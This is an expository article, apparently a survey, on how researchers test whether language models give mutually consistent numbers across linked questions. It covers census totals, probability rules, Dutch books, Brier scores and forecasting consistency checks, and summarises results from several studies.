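# Testing language models for consistency across linked quantitative claims

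## What it means for separately given numbers to fit together

People increasingly ask language models for numbers, such as the population of a neighbourhood, the share of adults who smoke, or the chance that a share price falls tomorrow. Many of these numbers depend on one another. A city's population is the sum of the populations of its districts, and the chances of rain and no rain add up to 100%. When a known equation or inequality relates two or more numbers, those numbers are linked claims, and the equation or inequality is their constraint. A set of numbers is coherent if it satisfies all its constraints.

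To test consistency, a researcher asks a model for several linked numbers, each in a fresh conversation, and checks whether the answers satisfy the constraint that links them. If they do not, at least one of them is wrong. The researcher can tell this without knowing the true values, so the test works even for areas without published statistics or events that have not happened yet. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) scores forecasts of stock returns on trading days as far as ten years away. The test also matters for everyday use, because someone who asks for a total this week and one of its parts next week may get contradictory figures and be unable to tell from either conversation alone.

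### Three kinds of constraint

The simplest constraint is that a total equals the sum of its parts. The US Census Bureau divides counties into tracts and tracts into block groups, with no overlaps and nothing left over, so a tract's population equals the sum of its block groups' populations. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked models for these figures one area at a time. Grok 4.7 gave a population of 5,821 for Tract 6609, in the Chicago Lawn area of Chicago. It gave 1,350, 1,254 and 1,842 for the tract's three block groups, which add up to 4,446. The residual, which is the gap between a direct answer and the value implied by the other answers, is 1,375 people, or 24% of the tract answer.

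The rate for a whole population must equal the weighted average of the rates for its groups. Suppose a model gives a smoking rate of 20% for men and 12% for women, and men make up 49% of adults. The rate for all adults must then be 0.49 × 20% + 0.51 × 12% = 15.9%. If the model answers 18% to the direct question, the residual is 2.1 percentage points. An answer of 22% would be inconsistent with the group rates whatever the share of men, because a weighted average of 12% and 20% must lie within that range. This is an application of the law of total probability, under which an overall probability is the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each condition is. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues, 2026) tests models against this law by splitting a population into finer and finer groups.

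A conditional rate links the chance that two things both happen to the chance of one of them:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If there is a 40% chance of rain tomorrow and a 25% chance of warm weather given rain, the chance of a warm, rainy day is the product of the two, 10%. A model that gives the first two numbers but puts the chance of a warm, rainy day at 20% in another conversation has contradicted itself. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, apply this rule to a model's confidence in its own answers. For example, to answer where a film's director was born, a model must first identify the director. Its confidence in the final answer should therefore equal its confidence in the director's identity times its confidence in the birthplace, given that it has the right director.

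The smoking example uses this product. Men who smoke make up 9.8% of all adults (49% × 20%) and women who smoke make up 6.1%. The two add up to the share of all adults who smoke.

A set of numbers can be inconsistent even when no equation fixes the value of any one of them. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, describe a case from weather forecasting. If the chance of rain stays at 40% and the chance of a warm and rainy day stays at 10%, a 75% chance of warm weather would make the chance of a day that is warm, rainy, or both 75 + 40 − 10 = 105%, which is impossible. They define stated probabilities as coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them, and this definition covers every such case.

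### Why each number gets its own conversation

In separate elicitation, the researcher asks for each number in its own conversation, so that the model cannot adjust one answer to fit another. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tests the law of total probability this way, asking for the probability of an event, the probability of each possible condition, and the probability of the event under each condition. With two conditions, this takes five conversations.

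Joint elicitation puts all the linked questions into one prompt, which removes most contradictions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B about 14 linked events at once, they found almost no incoherence, although asking the same questions in separate sessions had produced plenty. Joint answers about census areas also added up, but Shah and colleagues found that the models chose a total for the tract and divided it among the block groups, often in proportion to land area. Joint answers therefore show that a model can make figures add up, but they are weak evidence about whether its estimates would agree if it were asked about the tract and each block group separately. Andrews and Sarkar chose single questions because, in ordinary use, different questions reach a model in sessions that share no context.

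The questions also have to concern the same quantity. If "smoking rate" includes e-cigarettes in the question about men but not in the question about all adults, a gap between the answers doesn't show that they are inconsistent. The prompts in the first census experiment specify the survey and its years, the American Community Survey for 2018 to 2022, for both tracts and block groups.

### What a residual proves

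Call the true value t, the direct answer d, and the value that the other answers imply m. The distance from d to m cannot be larger than the distance from d to t plus the distance from t to m:

|d − m| ≤ |d − t| + |m − t|

The left side is the residual, which we can compute directly. It is a lower bound on the right side, the combined error of the two estimates, which nobody can compute without knowing the truth. In the smoking example, the two errors add up to at least 2.1 points, so at least one of the estimates, 18% or 15.9%, is off by at least 1.05 points. Potash uses the same inequality for probabilities.

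The bound doesn't show which number is wrong. The true smoking rate could be 18%, in which case the error is in the group rates, or in the share of men if the model supplied that figure too. The true rate could also be 15.9%, 17% or 30%. Potash's test questions have exact answers, so he could check where the error was, and it differed by model. When residuals were large, the direct answers from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were further from the truth than the values implied by its other answers. The reverse was true of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

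The errors can be large even when the residual is small. The Census Bureau's figure for Tract 6609 is 5,631. Grok's direct answer was off by 190 and the sum of its block groups was off by 1,185, in opposite directions, so the two errors add up to its residual of 1,375. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave 3,218 for the tract and block groups that sum to 3,354. Its residual was 136 people, about 4%, but both totals were about 40% too low.

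A model asked the same question twice often gives two different numbers, which makes any residual harder to interpret. Models normally choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, but answers vary even when it is set to zero. For the two main models in the census study, two runs of the same question about the same area differed by a median of 12% to 14%. Even if a model's underlying estimates fitted together perfectly, its answers would still break the constraint by some amount, called the noise floor.

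Shah and colleagues used simulation to estimate how large a residual run-to-run variation alone would produce. They adjusted each model's average answers until they added up exactly, creating an artificial model with no incoherence. They then added back each area's run-to-run variation, averaged over as many runs as in the real test, and measured the residual. They repeated this a thousand times. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the typical simulated residual was 5% to 6%, depending on how they modelled the noise. The real residual was 12%, higher than in any of the simulations.

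Potash instead asks the same question in three phrasings. Residuals of, say, +6, −5 and −1 points would suggest that the answers are unstable but coherent on average, whereas residuals of +6, +5 and +7 would suggest a contradiction that persists across phrasings.

If a model's individual answers conflict, at least one is wrong, even when noise explains the conflict, and a user who asks each question only once gets those noisy answers. Researchers need the noise floor to support the stronger claim that the model's estimates disagree even on average.

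### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is how close the answers are to the true values. Perfectly accurate numbers are always coherent, because the true values satisfy the constraint, but coherent numbers can be inaccurate. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails is coherent, because the two add up to 100%, but both numbers are far from the true 50%. A forecaster who gives heads and tails a 55% chance each is incoherent but much closer to the truth.

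A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and measuring it requires knowing the outcomes. A calibrated forecaster can still be incoherent. For example, if exactly one of three outcomes will occur, a forecaster might give 50% to each outcome and 50% to each outcome's negation. One outcome and two negations will be true, which is three of the six statements, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated over the six. But the probabilities of the three outcomes add up to 150%, when they should add up to 100%.

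In this case, the probabilities of each outcome and its negation add up to 100%, so a test of only those pairs would find no inconsistency. The calibration also depends on which questions are included. Over the three outcomes alone, statements given a probability of 50% come true only a third of the time.

Matta and colleagues point to an even simpler way for a model to be calibrated. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and gives each one a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to tell a sound answer from a guess. On a two-step question, giving 60% to each step and to the whole answer breaks the product rule, which requires 36% for the whole.

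### Sure losses and the Brier score

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets to explain what is wrong with incoherent probabilities. He treated each stated probability as the price at which the forecaster will buy or sell a ticket worth $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If a forecaster gives 55% to heads and 55% to tails, a bettor can sell them both tickets for $1.10, and the forecaster collects only $1 however the coin lands. If the forecaster gives 45% to each, the bettor can buy both tickets from them for 90 cents and collect $1.

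A Dutch book is a set of bets at the stated probabilities that profits whatever happens. De Finetti proved that, for a finite collection of events, a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. No Dutch book can be made against the forecaster who says 90% and 10%, because the two tickets together cost $1. A bettor could still expect to win money from this forecaster over time, but would need to know that the coin is fair. To exploit the 55% and 55%, the bettor needs to know only that the coin has two sides.

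Philosophers disagree about how much this proves about rational belief. A person can refuse the bets, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, and someone who could lose money may never actually lose it. Nobody places bets when language models are tested. Andrews and Sarkar use a linear program to compute the largest profit a bettor could guarantee, and treat it only as a measure of how incoherent a set of answers is. They add that it measures a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to anything like beliefs.

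De Finetti's second argument rests on scoring forecasts against what happens. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced a score for weather forecasts that is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster with 90% for heads and 10% for tails scores 0.01 when the coin lands heads and 0.81 when it lands tails, an average of 0.41 for a fair coin. The one with 55% on each side scores 0.2525 on every toss, so an incoherent forecast can do far better than a coherent one. But a coherent forecast of 50% on each side scores 0.25 on every toss, slightly better than the incoherent one.

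Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with a lower penalty however events turn out, and that no forecast beats a coherent one in every outcome. Their proof covers the Brier score and every other continuous score under which forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. De Finetti had already proved the result for the Brier score. He also showed that avoiding sure losses and avoiding a guaranteed worse score are the same requirement, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) explain in *Dominating countably many forecasts*.

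A forecaster can be calibrated and still give probabilities that don't fit together. If exactly one of three outcomes will occur, a forecaster who gives 50% to each outcome and 50% to each negation is calibrated, because three of the six statements will be true. But the probabilities of the three outcomes add up to 150%. This forecast has a Brier score of 0.25, while giving one third to each outcome and two thirds to each negation scores 0.22, which is better, whichever outcome occurs.

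The guaranteed improvement can be very small, though. If a model gives a fair coin a 95% chance of heads and a 15% chance of tails, projection, which moves the answers to the nearest coherent set of numbers, changes them to 90% and 10%. The new forecast scores 0.0025 better on every toss but is still far from the correct 50% for each side.

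## Basic rules of probability: complements, conjunctions and Bayes' rule

The simplest constraints on probabilities involve only one or two events. They include the rule for an event and its complement (the event not happening), and the conjunction rule, under which a day that is both rainy and cold cannot be more likely than a rainy day. Psychologists have tested people on these rules for decades. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, gave the same kind of test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2.

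They wrote 24 pairs of events for the year 2025, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society. For each pair they asked separately for the chance of A, of B, of both, of at least one, and of each without the other. The models had to reply with a number and nothing else. Unlike later forecasting tests, the study did not score the answers against what happened. It combined them into eight sums that equal zero for any coherent set of answers. Two of them are:

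P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

In the upper sum, adding the chances of rain and cold counts cold, rainy days twice, so subtracting the chance of such a day once gives the chance of rain or cold. The lower sum works because every day with rain or cold is either rainy or cold without rain.

The models broke these rules systematically. Sums with as many plus terms as minus terms, like the upper one, came out close to zero on average. Sums with one extra plus term came out above zero, and those with two extra were about twice as far above it. People show the same pattern. The larger model in each family deviated less, but no model was coherent.

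### A pull towards 50%

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment. It assumes that people have coherent underlying probabilities but cannot read them off directly. To judge the chance of rain, a person calls to mind N days and counts the rainy ones. Because a small sample can mislead, the person also leans towards 50%, which has the same effect as adding β imaginary rainy days and β imaginary dry days to the count. If the underlying probability is p, the average answer is:

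(N × p + β) / (N + 2β)

Suppose that N is 8 and β is 1. Every answer is then 80% of the underlying probability plus 10 percentage points. With made-up figures for rain and cold, this gives:

| Event | Underlying probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 40% | 42% |
| Cold | 30% | 34% |
| Rain and cold | 10% | 18% |
| Rain without cold | 30% | 34% |
| Cold without rain | 20% | 26% |
| Rain or cold | 60% | 58% |

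The 10 points added to each answer cancel only when a sum has as many plus terms as minus terms. The sum with two of each is 42 + 34 − 18 − 58 = 0, so it shows no violation. The sum with one extra plus term is 42 + 26 − 58 = 10 points. Splitting "rain or cold" into its three separate cases gives a sum with two extra plus terms, 34 + 26 + 18 − 58 = 20 points.

A check on complements cannot detect this distortion either. The forecaster would answer 58% for "no rain", which adds up to 100% with the 42% for "rain", although both answers differ from the forecaster's underlying probabilities.

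The Bayesian Sampler also predicts how much repeated answers vary. Zhu and Griffiths asked each question five times and found the most variation when the average answer was near 50% and the least near 0% or 100%, so a plot of variance against the mean forms an inverted U. In the example above, answers would have a standard deviation of 14 points for an event with an underlying probability of 50% and 8 points for one at 10%. The noise floor of a test therefore depends on how close its answers are to 50%.

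This fit does not establish that language models draw samples. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, predicts the same pattern, and the data cannot distinguish between the two theories. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because one can describe next-word prediction mathematically as Bayesian inference about a hidden cause. They acknowledge that this description assumes, roughly, that the order of the data does not matter, which may not hold for individual words.

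### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. For two competing hypotheses it takes a simple form:

ratio after the evidence = ratio before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests models on Bayes' rule. It measures the probability that a model assigns to particular words as the continuation of a text, instead of asking the model for numbers.

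One of their ten topics is novelists. They measured the prior ratio by comparing the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words after "My favourite author is". For the posterior ratio, they added the evidence before this prompt, in a sentence saying that the speaker prefers reading social observers. For the likelihood ratio, they named the favourite author first and compared the probability of the words "social observers" for each author. They used a separate instance of the model for each measurement.

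Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the change in the log ratio should equal the log of the likelihood ratio. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between these two quantities over 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and conversation history. It rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with 15 billion parameters. Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size.

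A high correlation is compatible with a large violation of Bayes' rule, because correlation does not measure the size of the updates. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the coefficient was 0.74, but the typical update on the log scale was 46% of what Bayes' rule requires. If the model starts with Shakespeare twice as probable as Austen, and the evidence is four times as probable for an Austen reader as for a Shakespeare reader, Austen should end up twice as probable as Shakespeare. An update 46% of that size leaves the two almost equally probable. Every model in the study updated too little, though the larger ones mostly came closer to the right amount.

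Imran and colleagues preferred correlation to an average error because a model that gives every word the same probability has an error of zero. Such a model never updates, and its own likelihood ratios imply that it shouldn't. Their results cover only models trained on raw text, with up to about 15 billion parameters. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends the coefficient to probabilities that models state and to those a probe recovers from the models' internal activity.

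Larger models did systematically worse than smaller ones on some of the constraints in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which also examined the probabilities of next words. For example, "alcohol" should be a plausible ending to "When driving, it is not safe to drink" and an implausible one when the "not" is missing.

### Simple checks that newer models pass

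More recent chat models do well on the rules for one or two events. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 a task from an earlier study of people, which asked for the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states in the 2020 election. GPT-5 answered in the role of 553 of the original participants, matched by age, gender, education and region. Its probabilities for an event and its complement almost always added up to 100%, unlike the people's. It sometimes rated "A and B" as more likely than one of the two events, but never as more likely than both, a mistake people sometimes made.

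*OptimismBench* (2026) found no violations of the conjunction rule in English for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. Sonnet also had no violations in eight of the nine other languages. All five models did much worse when questions varied the strength of a factor that should move the probability steadily in one direction. They reversed the direction in 28% to 33% of cases.

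A model can pass some of these checks without being informative. Mohammad and Hasan point out in *Coherence Under Commitment* that it can pass a negation test by never committing to a statement or its negation. Passing tests of simple rules also doesn't mean a model will pass tests of harder ones. Potash found that frontier models were persistently incoherent when they had to infer the condition from context.

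### Calibrated confidence that breaks the rules

Matta and colleagues created CoherenceBench, called C1 in the full paper, to test the confidence that models attach to their own answers. It has three axes:

- Structural coherence is whether the confidences obey the rules of probability.
- Faithfulness is whether they stay the same when the question or the answer is reworded.
- Usefulness covers calibration and whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

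The main experiments measured the confidence of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways. The researchers asked it to state a probability, asked whether its answer was true and recorded the probability of the word "True", or asked the question 16 times and counted how many answers agreed.

The model's stated confidence was nearly always close to 100%. On two-step questions, this produced an average residual of only 6 points on the product rule, because 100% × 100% is 100%. But when the model gave different answers to the same question in different runs, it stated nearly 100% confidence in each, so their total exceeded 100% by more than 500 points on average.

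Agreement between runs was the best calibrated of the three measures. Its calibration error, a typical gap between confidence and the share of right answers, was 0.25, compared with 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.70 for the probability of "True". Yet agreement between runs still violated the product rule by 26 points on average. On 31% of the two-step questions, confidence in the whole answer was higher than confidence in the last step when the first step was supplied. An example would be having more confidence in where a film's director was born before being told who the director is than after.

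These figures support the claim that calibration and coherence can diverge, but an error of 0.25 is not good calibration. The stronger claim, that an incoherent model can look perfectly calibrated, rests on a constructed case in which a model gives every answer the same confidence. It is also uncertain how much of the 31% reflects the model's estimates. Sixteen runs give a noisy measure, so some reversals would occur by chance. A model that repeats the same mistake in every run also counts as fully confident. Matta and colleagues accept that a violation may come from treating agreement between runs as confidence.

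They also conclude that common ways of reducing calibration error leave structural violations unchanged, but the detailed results are more mixed. Telling Llama 3 8B to think step by step cut its calibration error from 0.27 to 0.21 and its product-rule residual from 24 to 14 points. A version of Llama 3.1 70B with further training on human preferences had a slightly lower calibration error than the original, but its product-rule residual was 15% larger.

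### Models that output label probabilities

Some models now return probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe's Jev, released in September 2026, takes a text and a question and returns the probability of "yes", or of each label on a list. Software can act on that number, for example by passing a case to a person when the probability is too low. The way the designer phrased the question may therefore change how the system behaves.

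In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev on 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In most items, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. They also asked which label is right. For comparison, they put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with its reasoning mode off. They read its probabilities from the first word of its answer and, for some questions, also asked it to state them.

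| 480 pairs of "is it X?" and "is it not X?" | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average residual, in percentage points | 6.4 | 29.3 | 12.2 |
| Pairs with "yes" more likely for both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" more likely for both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev's noise floor was 1.3 points, so chance variation between runs explains little of its residual. The two ways of reading Qwen's probabilities produced errors in opposite directions, which suggests that part of the incoherence comes from how it was measured. Wording may also matter, since Jev's answers to "not X" and "one of the other two", which mean the same thing here, differed by 6 points on average, about as much as the residual.

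Jev did worse with three events than with two. When it was asked about the three labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 114% on average and exceeded 100% on 159 of the 160 items. A pull towards 50%, as in the Bayesian Sampler, would explain part of this. The three probabilities averaged 38.0% instead of 33.3%, and its answers about "one of the other two", which should average 66.7%, were 4.3 points too low. But the same pull should also lower its answers to "is it not X?", which were 0.7 points too high.

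The excess is also a calibration error, since only a third of the statements "the label is X" are true. Li and colleagues could detect the excess without knowing the correct label for any item. A calibration test using only the question "which label applies?" would not detect it, because Jev's answers to that question always add up to 100%.

Jev's residuals were largest when its probabilities were near 50%. They averaged 14 points when its probability for a label was between 30% and 70%, and 2 points when it was below 10% or above 90%. The residuals for Qwen's first-word probabilities did not shrink in this way, and averaged 27 points even where those probabilities were most extreme. Jev's most probable label was right for 64% of the items, compared with 56% for Qwen.

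### Breaking one decision into two

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested Jev and a smaller open model, Laya, on labels arranged in a hierarchy. The 2,500 texts came from TREC, which sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and from CLINC150 and MASSIVE, which sort requests to a virtual assistant. For each text, Joy asked the models for the broad category, for the specific label directly, and for the specific label assuming each category in turn was correct. The probability of a label should equal the probability of its category times the probability of the label given that category.

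One question in TREC is how far the service line is from the net in tennis. Jev gave a 71% chance that the answer is numeric, and a 100% chance that it is a distance if it is numeric. The product is 71%, but Jev's direct answer for "distance" was 83%, a residual of 12 points. Laya's answers implied 95% for "distance", but its direct answer was 0.01% because it put nearly all the probability on "sport".

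Joy also compared the probability each model gave directly to each broad category with the sum of its probabilities for the specific labels in that category. To make the two match, Jev would have to move 22% to 35% of its probability to other categories, depending on the collection, and Laya would have to move 42% to 69%.

Replacing the direct answers with the products made Jev's predictions worse and Laya's better. On CLINC150, Jev's accuracy fell from 91% to 68% and its Brier score, summed over all labels, rose from 0.14 to 0.44. Laya's accuracy rose from 23% to 44% and its Brier score fell from 0.91 to 0.71. Jev also did worse and Laya better on the other two collections.

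Some of Jev's disagreement comes from the category names. When a user wanted help with an electricity bill, Jev gave the correct label, "pay bill", 100% when asked directly. When asked for the category, it favoured "utility" and gave 0% to "banking", where CLINC150 puts bill payments, so the product for "pay bill" was zero. In such cases the two questions may not concern the same quantity, and the labels are at least partly at fault. Laya had a more basic problem. Listing the same options in a different order changed its direct answer in 62% to 77% of comparisons, so much of its incoherence may be sensitivity to presentation.

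Accuracy and calibration did not always improve together. On MASSIVE, the products raised Laya's accuracy from 24% to 33% and slightly improved its Brier score, but its calibration error rose from 0.05 to 0.12. Its direct answers were usually wrong, but their confidence was correspondingly low.

A larger disagreement between the direct and reconstructed probabilities was some indication of error. In five of the six combinations of model and collection, the two probabilities were further apart on texts where the direct answer was wrong than on texts where it was right. The exception was Jev on TREC.

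## Forecasts on logically linked questions

Researchers can score a forecast only once they know the outcome, which takes years for a question about 2035. Testing models on past events is quicker, but Paleka et al. (2026) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information about the outcomes can leak into such tests in many ways.

Consistency checks can test forecasts without known outcomes. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed them in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for tasks where people cannot verify the answers, including tasks at which a model outperforms every person. Each check relies on a relation that correct answers to linked questions must satisfy, and people can verify that relation. A football team cannot win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it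 at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

The method also works outside forecasting. Rotating or mirroring a chess position with no pawns and no castling does not change who is winning. Yet Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any person, changed its evaluation by more than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 for 6.1% of 200,000 such positions.

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions and their variants. They asked each question several times and used the median answer. The table shows the share of question sets with a strong violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

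| Check | What coherence requires | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts for later years move in only one direction, as sports records do | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

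Random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations, judging by a test that repeated the identical question four times.

GPT-4's scores on negation and Bayes' rule are not comparable, although it seems to do much worse on Bayes' rule. A negation score of 0.2 means a residual of 20 percentage points. The Bayes' rule score is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of only 4 points also gives a score of 0.2.

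Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of paraphrasing rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to only five question sets, so this is weak evidence that the instruction made consistency worse on those checks, but the improvement on negation clearly did not extend to the other checks.

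### Generating the questions

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) turned this approach into an automated test. It also put all violations on a common scale and compared consistency with accuracy.

The researchers began with single yes-or-no questions. They took 242 from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, and used language models to write another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions concerned events between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended, so the researchers knew the outcomes but the training data did not include them.

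GPT-4o then combined the questions into tuples, or sets of linked questions. For example, one question was whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, and another was whether Canada will adopt a nationwide AI policy by then. GPT-4o wrote a third question on whether both will happen. The third question had to repeat all the detailed criteria of the first two because the forecaster would see it on its own.

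Many combinations of questions would be strange, such as the value of SpaceX given a good rice harvest in Sri Lanka. The researchers therefore had a language model rate how relevant the questions in 2,000 candidate combinations were to each other, and kept the top 200 for each check.

In the last step, a language model rejected tuples without the intended logical relation. This step matters because a coherent forecaster could fail a consistency check on an invalid tuple. The model's instructions include an example of an invalid tuple that is easily mistaken for a valid one. If at least half of the world's population lives in Asia in 2050, it does not follow that Asia has at least 3 billion residents, because that also depends on the size of the world's population.

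The forecasters answered each question separately.

### The ten checks

| Check | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
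| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) |
| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) |

The And check sets a lower limit as well as an upper one on the chance that A and B both happen. If A has an 80% chance and B a 70% chance, the chance of both is at least 50%, because the two chances add up to 50 points more than 100%.

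ExpEvidence (expected evidence) is the law of total probability. One tuple contains questions about the chance that the space industry's yearly revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, the chance that the Democrats will win the House of Representatives in 2026, and the chance that revenue will exceed that amount if they win and if they do not.

### Measuring a violation by guaranteed profit

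The arbitrage metric treats the forecasts as prices and asks how much a bettor could be sure of winning. At fixed prices, a bettor could repeat a Dutch book without limit, so any incoherence would yield an infinite profit. Paleka and colleagues instead assume a market in which the price moves as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p to q receives this many dollars, where log is the natural logarithm and a negative amount is a loss:

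- log(q / p) if the event happens
- log((1 − q) / (1 − p)) if it does not

The metric is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee whatever happens.

Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of not winning. If these forecasts are treated as market prices, a bettor exploiting the inconsistency does best by moving them to 44.9% and 55.1%, which add up to 100%.

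| Bet | If the party wins | If it does not win |
|---|---|---|
| "Wins", moved from 50% to 44.9% | −10.65 cents | +9.62 cents |
| "Does not win", moved from 60% to 55.1% | +11.66 cents | −8.61 cents |
| Total | about +1 cent | about +1 cent |

For a negation tuple, there is a formula for this profit. If a is the forecast for the event and b the forecast for its negation:

profit = −2 × log(√(a × (1 − b)) + √((1 − a) × b))

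With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, this gives −2 × log(√0.20 + √0.30) = 0.010, or 1 cent.

The same approach covers conditional probabilities. In the earlier weather example, the forecasts were 40% for rain, 25% for warm weather given rain, and 20% for a warm, rainy day, although the first two imply 10%. The bettor moves the three prices to 42.9%, 33.3% and 14.3%, which are consistent because the third is the product of the first two. The bet on warm weather given rain is void if it stays dry, and the bettor makes 2 cents whatever the weather. For most of the other checks the algebra is unwieldy, so Paleka and colleagues compute the profit numerically.

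The metric penalises errors more heavily near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its negation add up to 90%, while forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110%. Both pairs are 10 points away from 100%, but the guaranteed profit is 5.7 cents for the first pair and 1 cent for the second. In the first pair, the 89% forecast implies an 11% chance that the event does not happen, which is eleven times the 1% forecast for the negation.

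### Allowing for noise

A tuple fails the arbitrage test if the guaranteed profit is at least 1 cent. This threshold allows small discrepancies, such as a model giving a candidate a 48% chance in one run and 50% in the next.

The frequentist metric builds in an allowance for noise directly. It imagines a forecaster with a sound picture of the world who simulates the future 400 times for each question and reports how often the event occurs. Because each question gets its own simulations, the answers would miss the constraint slightly by chance. The metric divides the residual by a measure of how large such chance gaps tend to be. For negation, it is:

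|a + b − 1| / √(a × (1 − a) + b × (1 − b) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both forecasts are certain. For forecasts of 50% and 60%, the result is 0.10 / 0.70 = 0.143. This tuple fails because its score is above the threshold of 0.129, which the imaginary forecaster would exceed about 1% of the time. Forecasts of 50% and 59% score 0.128 and just pass.

The number 400 was chosen rather than derived from measurements of how much any model's answers vary. It implies that repeated answers near 50% have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A model with noisier answers would often fail even if its estimates were coherent on average. The failure rates therefore cannot separate lasting contradictions from random variation in a model's answers. The simulations by Shah and colleagues and Potash's rephrased questions are designed to make that distinction.

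### How often models fail

The tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Several answered both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 15 forecasters in all. These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's. For each check, most forecasters answered 200 tuples from the forecasting websites and 300 from the news.

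The table shows how often o1-mini failed under the arbitrage metric. It also shows the correlation, across forecasters, between average violation and Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | o1-mini failures, websites | o1-mini failures, news | Correlation with Brier score, websites | Correlation with Brier score, news |
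|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| AndOr | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Cond | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
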